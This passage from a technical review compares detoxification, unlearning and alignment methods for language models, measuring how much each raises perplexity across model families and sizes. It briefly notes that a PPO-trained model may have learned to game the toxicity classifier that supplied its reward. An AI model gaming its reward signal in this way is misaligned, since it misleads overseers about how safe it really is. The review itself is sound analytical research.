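Here $\mu$ is a direction shared by nearly all text, the columns of $B$ are toxic directions, and the columns of $C$ are directions for topic and context. The vectors $f$ and $g$ give the amount of each toxic and context direction, and $u^+$ and $u^-$ are noise. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the context and leaves the toxic part, some of $\mu$, and noise.

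The edit goes through the chosen layers one at a time:

1. Run all the texts through the model and record one vector for each. Stack the toxic vectors as the rows of $X^+$ and the neutral ones as the rows of $X^-$, then subtract: $T_0 = X^+ - X^-$.
2. Average the neutral vectors to get $\mu$, and remove the component along $\mu$ from every row of the differences. This step is called centring: $T = T_0\left(I - \mu\mu^\top / \lVert\mu\rVert^2\right)$.
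3. Apply singular value decomposition, $T = U\Sigma V^\top$, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the differences they account for. Treat the first $k$ columns of $V$, written $s_1, \dots, s_k$, as the toxic directions, and combine them into $P = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j s_j^\top$.
4. Replace the layer's feed-forward weights $W$ with $W_{\text{edited}} = (I - P)\,W$.

The columns of $W$ are the value vectors that neurons add to the representation. The last step deletes the part of each value vector that lies along a toxic direction. If the only toxic direction were (1, 0), for example, the value vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4). Afterwards, no feed-forward neuron in an edited layer can push the representation in a toxic direction, whatever the input.

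Some toxicity remains after these edits, possibly in part because attention and the unedited layers can still contribute to it. Combinations of non-toxic vectors can also reconstruct the toxic vectors that an edit has removed, according to *Projecting Out the Malice* by Duan, Yin and colleagues.

For GPT-2 Medium, Uppaal and colleagues set $k$ to 2. To interpret the directions, they listed the tokens most associated with each one in layer 14. The first direction was associated with obscenities, and the second with a mix of insults and informal words such as "really" and "kinda". The third and fourth were associated with words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which relate more to topic than to toxicity.

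These topics appear because the subtraction doesn't cancel context completely. In one pair, the neutral text is about a short film and the toxic one is about a fire in a garbage dump. A large $k$ could therefore delete information about ordinary subjects. Even the second direction includes some harmless words.

Uppaal and colleagues also compared ProFS with DPO mathematically. In a simplified model, the first step of DPO moves the weights away from the same toxic directions, but the update also contains $\mu$ and noise. They therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of one DPO step. This comparison gives little information about DPO's many later steps, where most of its effect on perplexity may arise.

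### What happens when the edit is badly aimed

In GPT-2 Medium, ProFS reduced toxicity from 48.00% to 26.83% and raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 9%, from 29.70 to 32.50. Without centring, ProFS reduced toxicity to 9.91% but raised perplexity to 94.89, more than three times the original. Given "The quick brown fox", the model edited with centring continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", while the model edited without it continued with "urchin" and an invented Latin name.

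Part of the lower toxicity probably came from this loss of coherence, since a model that writes nonsense produces fewer recognisable insults.

The mean direction matters because it carries information about the most common tokens. In GPT-2, it favours the comma, "and", "the" and "in". It also nearly coincides with the strongest direction in the uncentred representations, so an edit made without centring them first is likely to delete it.

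Almost every sentence depends on punctuation and short function words. Log-loss rose by an average of 1.16 nats per token. If these words and punctuation marks made up 40% of the text and accounted for the whole rise, the model would assign each of them, on average, about one eighteenth of its former probability.

Later layers may also rely on the mean direction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a network can learn to use the average output of its layers as a constant, and cites evidence that removing a single outlier direction can drastically harm a model. Such reliance would help explain the damage, but Uppaal and colleagues didn't test for it.

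The choice of layers matters too:

| Layers edited in GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 | 1 |
| 1 to 24 (all) | 49.80 | 46.25 | 1.56 |
| 1 to 10 | 74.63 | 38.41 | 1.29 |
| 5 to 15 | 44.81 | 30.06 | 1.01 |
| 10 to 20 | 32.04 | 30.37 | 1.02 |
| 15 to 24 | 26.83 | 32.50 | 1.09 |

Editing the lowest ten layers made the model both more toxic and worse at predicting text. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing higher layers does less harm because lower layers handle basic features of language. The results only partly support this, because editing layers 10 to 20 reduced toxicity three-quarters as much as editing layers 15 to 24 but raised perplexity only about a quarter as much.

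More data makes the edit better at reducing toxicity without raising perplexity much further. With only five pairs, toxicity fell to 40.68%, about a third of the reduction achieved with 500 pairs, but perplexity rose to 31.19, more than half of the increase seen with 500. This is likely because the edit deletes two directions from each layer, however accurately they were estimated. Deleting a badly estimated direction reduces toxicity less but still removes useful information.

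Mislabelled pairs, on the other hand, have little effect on ProFS. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and neutral labels on half the pairs, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.15%, with a perplexity of 31.96. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference, but singular value decomposition finds the same directions regardless of sign. Training with DPO on the same mislabelled data raised toxicity to 51.40%.

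### ProFS and DPO in five models

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS, using 500 pairs, with DPO, using 2,000. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and averaged the results over three runs. Mistral-SFT is Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Toxicity (%): original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS | Ratio: DPO | Ratio: ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
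| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

ProFS raised perplexity by 7% to 10% in four of the models and lowered it by 6% in OPT. Average scores on seven tests of reading and reasoning changed by less than one percentage point in each of the four larger models.

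The edit barely worked on OPT, so its lower perplexity doesn't make it the most robust family. Toxicity fell by only 3 points in OPT, compared with 21 in GPT-2. Dividing the rise in log-loss by the reduction in toxicity gives a fairer comparison. For every 10 points of toxicity removed, log-loss rose by 0.04 nats in GPT-2, 0.05 in Mistral, 0.10 in Mistral-SFT and 0.12 in GPT-J.

Some of that difference may come from the settings. According to the paper's appendix, Uppaal and colleagues edited 19 of GPT-J's 28 layers but only 13 of Mistral's 32. The main text lists different starting layers for most of the models. For GPT-2, the appendix is probably right, because editing the layers it lists, 15 to 24, gives exactly the main table's results in the layer experiment. The edit also removed more dimensions from the larger models (a $k$ of 10 instead of 2), but their representations are four times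 as wide, so the share removed was about 0.2% in every model.

Mistral-SFT's perplexity was already 10% higher than Mistral's before any safety edit, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning had raised perplexity by more than ProFS did in either model.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Mistral's perplexity by 28%, whereas Uppaal and colleagues, using pairs from the same dataset, found a rise of 0.4%. Yang and colleagues' training also reduced toxicity much more, by about 32 points compared with 6 on the same scale. Uppaal and colleagues used less data and trained the larger models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. Both groups started from Mistral 7B, so most of the gap probably reflects how strongly they trained it.

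ProFS raised output perplexity by 3%, compared with 9% for perplexity on WikiText-2. When the larger GPT-2 XL scored text written by GPT-2 Medium, perplexity was 18.51 before the edit and 19.03 after it. The comparison that follows measured only output perplexity.

### Three methods at equal settings

*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) compared three earlier methods that steer a model away from a toxic version of itself or from a module trained on toxic text. The toxic data were 25,150 examples of hate speech.

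**Task arithmetic** edits the weights. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the toxic data, works out how every weight changed, and subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of that change from the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta)$$

**LM-Steer** edits the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. It trains a single matrix $M$ on toxic text while all other weights stay fixed, then changes each embedding $e$ as the model writes:

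$$e' = e - \epsilon M e$$

**DExperts** leaves the weights and activations alone and changes the final probabilities. In the version tested here, it compares the original model's probability for each candidate token with the toxic copy's:

$$\text{score}(x) = (1+\beta)\ln p(x) - \beta \ln p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

Suppose the original model gives two words a probability of 0.1 each, and the toxic copy gives them 0.2 and 0.05. With $\beta$ set to 1.8, the second word becomes about 12 times as likely as the first.

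The same formula can also make nonsense more likely. If the original model gave a word a probability of 0.0001 and the toxic copy gave it 0.000001, that word would become four times as likely as one to which both models gave 0.1. Small errors in tiny probabilities can therefore greatly change the output.

Lu and colleagues prompted each model with text from ToxiGen, a collection of text containing implicit hate speech, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They used Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexity of the output. The table shows two of the methods at the same strength in three model families. The ratios are approximate because the figures come from separate sets of results that differ slightly.

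| Model | Unedited | Task arithmetic, λ = 0.14 | Ratio | LM-Steer, strength 0.0011 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 17.30 | 25.81 | 1.49 | 52.35 | 3.03 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.69 | 275.51 | 25.8 | 29.05 | 2.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.56 | 72.77 | 8.50 | 10.16 | 1.19 |

A claim that one model family is more fragile than another needs to specify the edit, because the ranking changes between methods. OPT was by far the most robust model under task arithmetic but the most fragile under LM-Steer. Llama 2 hardly changed under LM-Steer, yet its output perplexity rose more than eightfold under task arithmetic. At a $\beta$ of 1.8, DExperts raised output perplexity from 17.28 to 69.27 in GPT-2 XL but only from 17.30 to 25.92 in OPT.

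The same setting can edit one model more strongly than another. In task arithmetic, $\lambda$ multiplies the change that hate-speech training made to the weights. If that training changed Falcon more than OPT, the same $\lambda$ would produce a larger edit in Falcon. Differences in the scale of weights and activations could have a similar effect. The table shows what happens when a developer reuses one family's setting on another. This is a practical risk even if the models are equally robust.

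The reduction in toxicity also varies. At the setting in the table, task arithmetic reduced OPT's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation per prompt from 0.78 to 0.58. For Llama 2, Lu and colleagues chose a much lower $\lambda$ of 0.04 to protect fluency. Output perplexity rose to only 9.39, but the chance of a toxic continuation stayed at 0.58. At a $\lambda$ of 0.09, Falcon's chance fell from 0.60 to 0.52, but its output perplexity tripled. Task arithmetic therefore worked poorly for Llama 2 and Falcon even after tuning.

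These tuned results don't give a clear ranking of the families either. Lu and colleagues say they limited output perplexity to 10% above the highest value for their own method. For OPT this limit would be about 18, but they report perplexities of 25.89 for task arithmetic and 28.19 for DExperts.

The absolute values are hard to compare because the scorer is unedited Llama 2. That model has the lowest output perplexity partly because it is scoring its own text. Using this scorer doesn't hide damage to the edited Llama 2, however, because the scorer itself is never edited.

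### Is the damage caused by detoxification?

Lu and colleagues' own method, UniDetox, uses one set of training texts for all models instead of editing each model separately. They generated 640 short texts with GPT-2 XL, favouring tokens to which the ordinary model gave a higher probability than its toxic copy did. Because this kind of sampling can otherwise produce incoherent text, they filtered out tokens with less than a tenth of the top candidate's probability. They then fine-tuned all the models on these texts, without adjusting the settings for each family.

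The method is related to task arithmetic. For small changes to the weights,

$$\ln p(x) - \ln p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx -(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta)^\top \nabla_\theta \ln p(x)$$

The left side is the score used to select text, and $\nabla_\theta \ln p(x)$ is the direction in which training on that text moves the weights. Training on high-scoring text therefore moves the weights roughly away from the toxic copy. Because the information is now text, it can be used on a model with a different tokeniser or architecture.

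As a control, Lu and colleagues trained the same models on text that GPT-2 XL had written in the ordinary way. In the table, diversity is the number of different words divided by the length of the text, and MMLU is accuracy on the test of general knowledge. The gentle version of UniDetox used a learning rate of 0.00001 for 5,000 steps, the strong version used 0.00005 for 3,000 steps, and the control used 0.00001 for 2,000 steps.

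| Model | Training | Output perplexity | Diversity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | None | 17.30 | 0.25 | 34.36 |
| | Ordinary GPT-2 text | 21.37 | 0.23 | 34.16 |
| | UniDetox, gentle | 16.57 | 0.23 | 34.10 |
| | UniDetox, strong | 10.62 | 0.17 | 30.18 |
| Falcon-7B | None | 10.69 | 0.26 | 39.32 |
| | Ordinary GPT-2 text | 17.15 | 0.22 | 34.49 |
| | UniDetox, gentle | 31.61 | 0.22 | 33.57 |
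| | UniDetox, strong | 7.85 | 0.14 | 33.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 8.56 | 0.26 | 41.74 |
| | Ordinary GPT-2 text | 8.37 | 0.24 | 37.75 |
| | UniDetox, gentle | 9.04 | 0.24 | 37.30 |
| | UniDetox, strong | 7.70 | 0.16 | 36.25 |

The strong setting halved Llama 2's chance of a toxic continuation, from 0.58 to 0.29, and lowered its output perplexity from 8.56 to 7.70. But diversity fell by more than a third and MMLU accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, so the lower perplexity probably reflects narrower, more repetitive output rather than better language ability. OPT and Falcon showed the same pattern.

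Falcon's results also show that a single output perplexity is weak evidence about a model family. One version of UniDetox tripled Falcon's output perplexity, while another lowered it by about a quarter. A third version, with a looser filter and fewer training steps, gave 14.87.

Most of the loss in knowledge at the gentle setting seems to come from training on GPT-2's writing rather than from detoxification. Training on ordinary GPT-2 text produced about 90% of Llama 2's fall in MMLU accuracy and 84% of Falcon's, even though it used fewer steps. It also raised Falcon's output perplexity by 60%. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the rise in perplexity in Yang and colleagues' DPO experiment came from training on GPT-2 Medium's text.

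A chat model can react differently from its base model. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with an output perplexity of 3.77, which fits the earlier finding that chat models write predictable text. The gentle version of UniDetox raised its perplexity to 14.57 and the chance of a toxic continuation from 0.39 to 0.44. Training on GPT-2's text probably undid some of the model's earlier post-training, including part of what made it safe.

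### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some safety edits target what a model knows instead of its tone. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions that measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also introduced a method for removing such knowledge, the current form of which is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU uses gradient training only to change the activations in one chosen layer, and it updates just that layer and the two below it.

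RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation in the model being trained, $h_0(x)$ is the activation in the original model and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless target whose size depends on $c$. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

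An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, computed the difference between the activations for two prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a subject. It then moved the model in the novice direction. The project's code page, as mirrored on ecosyste.ms, describes RMU as a simpler replacement with similar performance.

The random target works because later layers receive activations that no longer carry useful information. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation*, show mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Perplexity on text about the dangerous subject should therefore rise, as intended, but a rise on unrelated text would be an unwanted side effect.

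The right settings vary widely between models. Zephyr-7B is a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and Yi-34B-Chat comes from the Chinese company 01.AI. The RMU row comes from *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which also mentions a search over other values of $c$. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Model and method | Retain weight α | Coefficient c | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
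|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 5,000 | 50 | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat, CUT | 7 | 50 | 76.3 → 30.9 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 1,200 | 7.5 | 64.7 → 28.8 | 58.5 → 56.9 |

With CUT, Yi's general knowledge score fell by 3.9 percentage points and Zephyr's by 1.5. This is only weak evidence that Yi's family is more fragile, because the two models differ in size and the retain weight was about 700 times as high for Zephyr as for Yi.

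The standard retain set is WikiText, which is a problem for measuring perplexity. *The WMDP Benchmark* also supplies retain texts on biology and computing, but CUT worked better with text unlike the forget set, since closely related text could reteach the model the removed material. Low WikiText perplexity after RMU would mainly show that the model had kept its activations on the kind of text used to preserve them in training. Perplexity on news, fiction or code would be a better test.

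Comparisons across families usually rely on test scores. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, using accuracy on hazardous questions and on MMLU. These scores do not measure how much RMU raises perplexity in each family.

The damage can also be concentrated in subjects close to the removed knowledge. In Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy on college biology only from 65.3% to 64.6%, but accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. In Yi, accuracy on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. When *The WMDP Benchmark* used the same method to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr, accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

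An average over Wikipedia would mostly hide such losses. If 1% of the tokens came from articles about virology and log-loss on those tokens rose by one nat, overall perplexity would rise by only 1%.

Training a model to keep its WikiText log-loss low does not guarantee that it keeps its other abilities. SCRUB, one of the methods compared with CUT, included that loss in its training objective, but Zephyr's MMLU accuracy still fell from 58.5% to either 51.9% or 53.7%, depending on which of the paper's two tables is correct. The tables differ much more on its conversation score, which fell from 7.33 to either 7.09 or 1.43.

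Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Each model again needed its own choice of layer and strength. In principle, a gate that opened only for dangerous subjects would not change perplexity on other text, so any rise there would come from the gate opening by mistake.

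## Does model size change the effect?

Model size changes how much safety training raises perplexity, but whether the rise is greater in larger or smaller models depends on the method. In the widest comparison, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, the largest model had the largest relative rise in perplexity and the smallest fall in toxicity. With at least one activation-steering method, perplexity rose more in a smaller model. The well-known finding that the alignment tax is higher for small models comes from benchmark scores, not perplexity.

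### From 126 million to 530 billion parameters

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, detoxified five models similar to GPT-3 that shared a pre-training corpus. They fine-tuned each model separately on two datasets, using ordinary next-token prediction for three passes through the data. The first dataset was about 150,000 web documents, the least toxic 2% of a larger collection. The second was the least toxic half of 100,000 documents that the model itself had generated.

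Wang and colleagues measured toxicity by generating 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts and counting the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. They measured perplexity on held-out text from the pre-training corpus. The table shows their results for fine-tuning all the weights.

| Parameters | Toxicity before | Perplexity before | Toxicity after web text | Perplexity ratio | Toxicity after own text | Perplexity ratio |
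|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 57% | 17.76 | 37% | 1.01 | 30% | 1.10 |
| 357M | 58% | 13.18 | 43% | 1.01 | 36% | 1.09 |
| 1.3B | 59% | 10.18 | 43% | 1.02 | 37% | 1.10 |
| 8.3B | 59% | 7.86 | 45% | 1.03 | 38% | 1.13 |
| 530B | 59% | 6.27 | 49% | 1.17 | 43% | 1.25 |

All five models started out about equally toxic, but the larger ones were harder to detoxify. Human raters found the same pattern. Training on text the models wrote themselves lowered the raters' average toxicity score by 0.10 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. More recently, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the same tendency, with larger models benefiting more from additional detoxification data.

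Training on self-written text raised log-loss by 0.10 nats in the smallest model and 0.23 nats in the largest. Absolute perplexity is misleading here because it rose slightly more in the smallest model, by 1.79 points compared with 1.59 in the largest.

The 530B model's learning rate was half that of the others. This might help explain why its toxicity fell less, but a lower rate would normally also do less damage to perplexity. But most of the size effect appears between 8.3B and 530B, and no model between those sizes was tested, so one unusual run at 530B could account for much of the trend.

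Training on self-generated text raised perplexity more than training on web text at every model size, probably because the models sampled each token only from the most likely ones, which together made up 90% of the probability. Training on such text makes a model assign too little probability to the rare words in real documents.

Toxic documents in the test set account for little of the rise in perplexity. When Wang and colleagues kept only the least toxic tenth of the test documents, fine-tuning on self-written text still raised the 1.3B model's perplexity by 9.8%, compared with 9.9% on the full set. Fine-tuning on web text raised it by 1.6% instead of 2.2%. These results support the earlier calculation that avoiding toxic text in itself raises perplexity very little.

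### Task arithmetic in GPT-2

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method of subtracting the weight changes that training on toxic text produces. They applied it to three sizes of GPT-2, using toxic comments from the web. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model, each starting with "I don't care if this is controversial", and measured the model's perplexity on WikiText-103.

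| GPT-2 model | Toxic texts before | Toxic texts after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124M) | 3.7% | 2.5% | 25.2 | 25.3 | 1.00 |
| Medium (355M) | 4.3% | 1.8% | 18.5 | 18.9 | 1.02 |
| Large (774M) | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 16.9 | 1.03 |

The edit reduced the number of toxic texts by about a third in the small model and five-sixths in the large one, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found with fine-tuning. The small model's improvement could be chance, as it amounts to 12 fewer toxic texts in 1,000.

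The perplexity figures can't show which size is more fragile because Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength of each edit by its effect on perplexity. They tried strengths in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. That limit allowed a rise of 2.0% in the small model and 3.0% in the large one. The small model's perplexity rose by only a fifth of the limit, either because the next step would have exceeded it or because the edit was already at the maximum strength of 1.0.

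### Steering and reinforcement learning in Qwen

*LinEAS* (2025) compares several ways of reducing toxicity in Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each method used only 32 toxic sentences, and the steering methods also used non-toxic ones for comparison. It measures perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and toxicity as the share of answers that a classifier flags on 2,546 prompts designed to provoke abuse. Before any intervention, that share was 23% for the smaller model and 25% for the larger.

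| Method | 1.5B: fall in toxicity (points) | 1.5B: perplexity ratio | 7B: fall in toxicity (points) | 7B: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with LoRA | 15.2 | 1.00 | 18.6 | 1.00 |
| LinEAS | 10.4 | 1.03 | 9.8 | 1.01 |
| Lin-ACT | 9.2 | 1.02 | 9.1 | 1.01 |
| ITI-C | 4.9 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| ReFT | 4.9 | 1.14 | 4.8 | 1.29 |
| CAA, all layers | 17.3 | 1.41 | 15.9 | 1.20 |

All the methods except PPO change activations. LinEAS and Lin-ACT, for example, rescale and shift individual activations so that those for toxic sentences resemble those for neutral ones.

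Most of the methods reduced toxicity by similar amounts in the two models, so the comparison is close to one at equal safety gain. Model size had no consistent effect. CAA raised perplexity more in the smaller model, while ReFT raised it more in the larger one. With the other four methods, the ratios for the two sizes differed by at most 0.02, and for LinEAS the difference was within the variation between runs.

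The CAA and ReFT results should be read with caution because both methods damaged the models. CAA cut accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 61% to 38% in the smaller model and from 74% to 49% in the larger one. *LinEAS* doesn't treat the two methods' toxicity reductions as valid, because a model that produced random sentences would also score low on toxicity.

The PPO result shows that reinforcement learning can reduce toxicity with almost no rise in perplexity at either size. But the same classifier provided the reward and later measured toxicity, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier.

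### Anthropic's benchmark results

The idea that large models avoid the alignment tax comes largely from two early Anthropic papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without a long prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. On Python coding problems, the prompt made small models worse but improved the 13B and 52B models. All the models in this comparison had received extra training on code, and the prompt didn't change their weights.

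The same paper introduced context distillation, which Meta later adapted for Llama 2. It trains a model to behave as if the prompt were always present, by minimising

$$D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \parallel p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. If the training worked perfectly, the new model's perplexity on ordinary text would equal the original model's perplexity on the same text after the prompt. Any rise would therefore come from the prompt's effect on the original model's predictions.

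The closest test to a perplexity measurement was LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction. Both the prompt and context distillation slightly reduced accuracy, and the drop didn't depend significantly on model size. Changing the passages' formatting had a much larger effect.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of different sizes with RLHF and averaged their accuracy over seven tests, including LAMBADA, general knowledge questions and school science questions. When the models saw no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average in small models and raised it at 13B and 52B. They warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

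A model can become more accurate while its perplexity rises. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer to a question and 0.03 to a wrong one, and RLHF lowers these to 0.01 and 0.005. The right answer is now more probable than the wrong one, but the model's log-loss on it has risen by 0.69 nats. RLHF also trains a model to respond to questions with answers, which can improve test scores without making it better at predicting articles.

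Both papers also predate DPO, and the RLHF study trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

### What ordinary fine-tuning predicts

Research on forgetting gives better grounds for expecting small models to suffer more. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text. None of this was safety training, but the researchers measured log-loss on pre-training text before and after. When the fine-tuning data contained no pre-training text, their formula for the rise was

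$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data and $N$ is the number of parameters. The constants $A$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the kind of text. For research papers, $A$ is 1,523, $E$ is 0.06, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of such papers should then raise log-loss by about 0.37 nats in the smallest model and 0.08 in the largest, giving perplexity ratios of 1.45 and 1.09.

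Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models can make room for new material only by losing some of their general ability, whereas larger models can learn it and keep most of their existing knowledge. But part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which they set at one-thirtieth of each model's peak pre-training rate. The resulting rate for the two largest models was about a third of the rate for the others.

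For a 530B model, the formula predicts a rise close to $E$, or 0.06 nats, but Wang and colleagues measured 0.15 nats with web text and 0.23 with self-written text. The disagreement isn't surprising, because the model is more than 400 times larger than any used to fit the formula. The two teams also used different rules for when to stop training. Bethune and colleagues took each model at the point where it best predicted new text of the kind it was learning, while Wang and colleagues trained every size for three passes over the data. A very large model may memorise a small dataset sooner, in which case three passes could be too many.

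### Elasticity

Researchers have also studied how easily further training undoes alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models, like springs, resist being moved from their pre-training distribution and return to it when disturbed. They call this property elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The number of bits needed to store a text is proportional to the model's log-loss on it, as with bits per byte. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a higher log-loss on the same text means a higher rate and worse compression.

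Ji and colleagues consider a large pre-training dataset, a smaller alignment dataset, and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. Their main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a normalised compression rate, $l$ is the size of the third dataset relative to the alignment dataset, and $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If pre-training used 2 trillion tokens and alignment 20 million, the disturbance would affect compression of the alignment data about 100,000 times as fast as compression of the pre-training data. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. Real models train on them one after another.

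Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and then levelled off. Versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training showed the same pattern.

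Ji and colleagues interpret the rapid fall as a return to the pre-training distribution, but they measured safety and sentiment scores, not log-loss on pre-training text. Larger models may also learn faster from unsafe examples, which would produce a similar fall even without a particular tendency to return to the original distribution.

Elasticity is therefore of little use for predicting perplexity immediately after safety training. One model's log-loss could rise by 0.5 nats and another's by 0.05, and further training could return both to where they started. The theory does fit the difficulty of detoxifying the 530B model, since a model that resists change should be harder to make safe. But if that resistance also protected its predictions of ordinary text, its perplexity should have risen only slightly, whereas it had the largest increase.

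### Do small models pay more?

The claim that safety training raises perplexity more in small models is unproven, and the widest comparison contradicts it. The claim has better support for post-training as a whole. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio of post-trained to base perplexity on WikiText-2 was 1.65 at 0.6B and 1.35 at 14B. But the pattern isn't universal. In Llama 2's chat models, wrong guesses increased proportionally more at 70B than at 7B.

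The claim could also mean either that small models lose more when every model gets the same training, or that they lose more for the same improvement in safety. If large models need more training to become equally safe, the second comparison will be less favourable to them than the first. Wang and colleagues ran enough variations on their two largest models to show the difference between the two comparisons.

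| Training | 8.3B: toxicity | 8.3B: perplexity ratio | 530B: toxicity | 530B: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, all weights | 45% | 1.03 | 49% | 1.17 |
| Web text, adapters | 45% | 1.02 | 49% | 1.07 |
| Own text, all weights | 38% | 1.13 | 43% | 1.25 |
| Own text, all weights, twice the data | not tested | not tested | 41% | 1.26 |
| Own text, all weights, five passes | not tested | not tested | 39% | 1.54 |
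| Own text, adapters | 38% | 1.13 | 41% | 1.15 |

After the models were fine-tuned for three passes on text they had written themselves, perplexity rose by 13% in the 8.3B model and 25% in the 530B model. The larger model needed five passes to reach almost the same toxicity as the smaller one. By then its perplexity had risen by 54%, and its log-loss had risen more than three times as much as the smaller model's.

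Adapters, small trainable layers added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, removed most of that disadvantage. With adapters and self-written text, the 530B model had 41% toxicity and a 15% rise in perplexity, close to the 8.3B model's 38% and 13%. So the 530B model's greater rise in perplexity without adapters came largely from fine-tuning all the weights, rather than from size alone.

The available comparison of refusal training by model size again uses benchmarks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table compares their gains on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, with their losses on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

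| Model | Supervised: safety gain (points) | Supervised: instruction loss (points) | DPO: safety gain (points) | DPO: instruction loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 48.1 | 5.4 | 36.3 | 6.5 |
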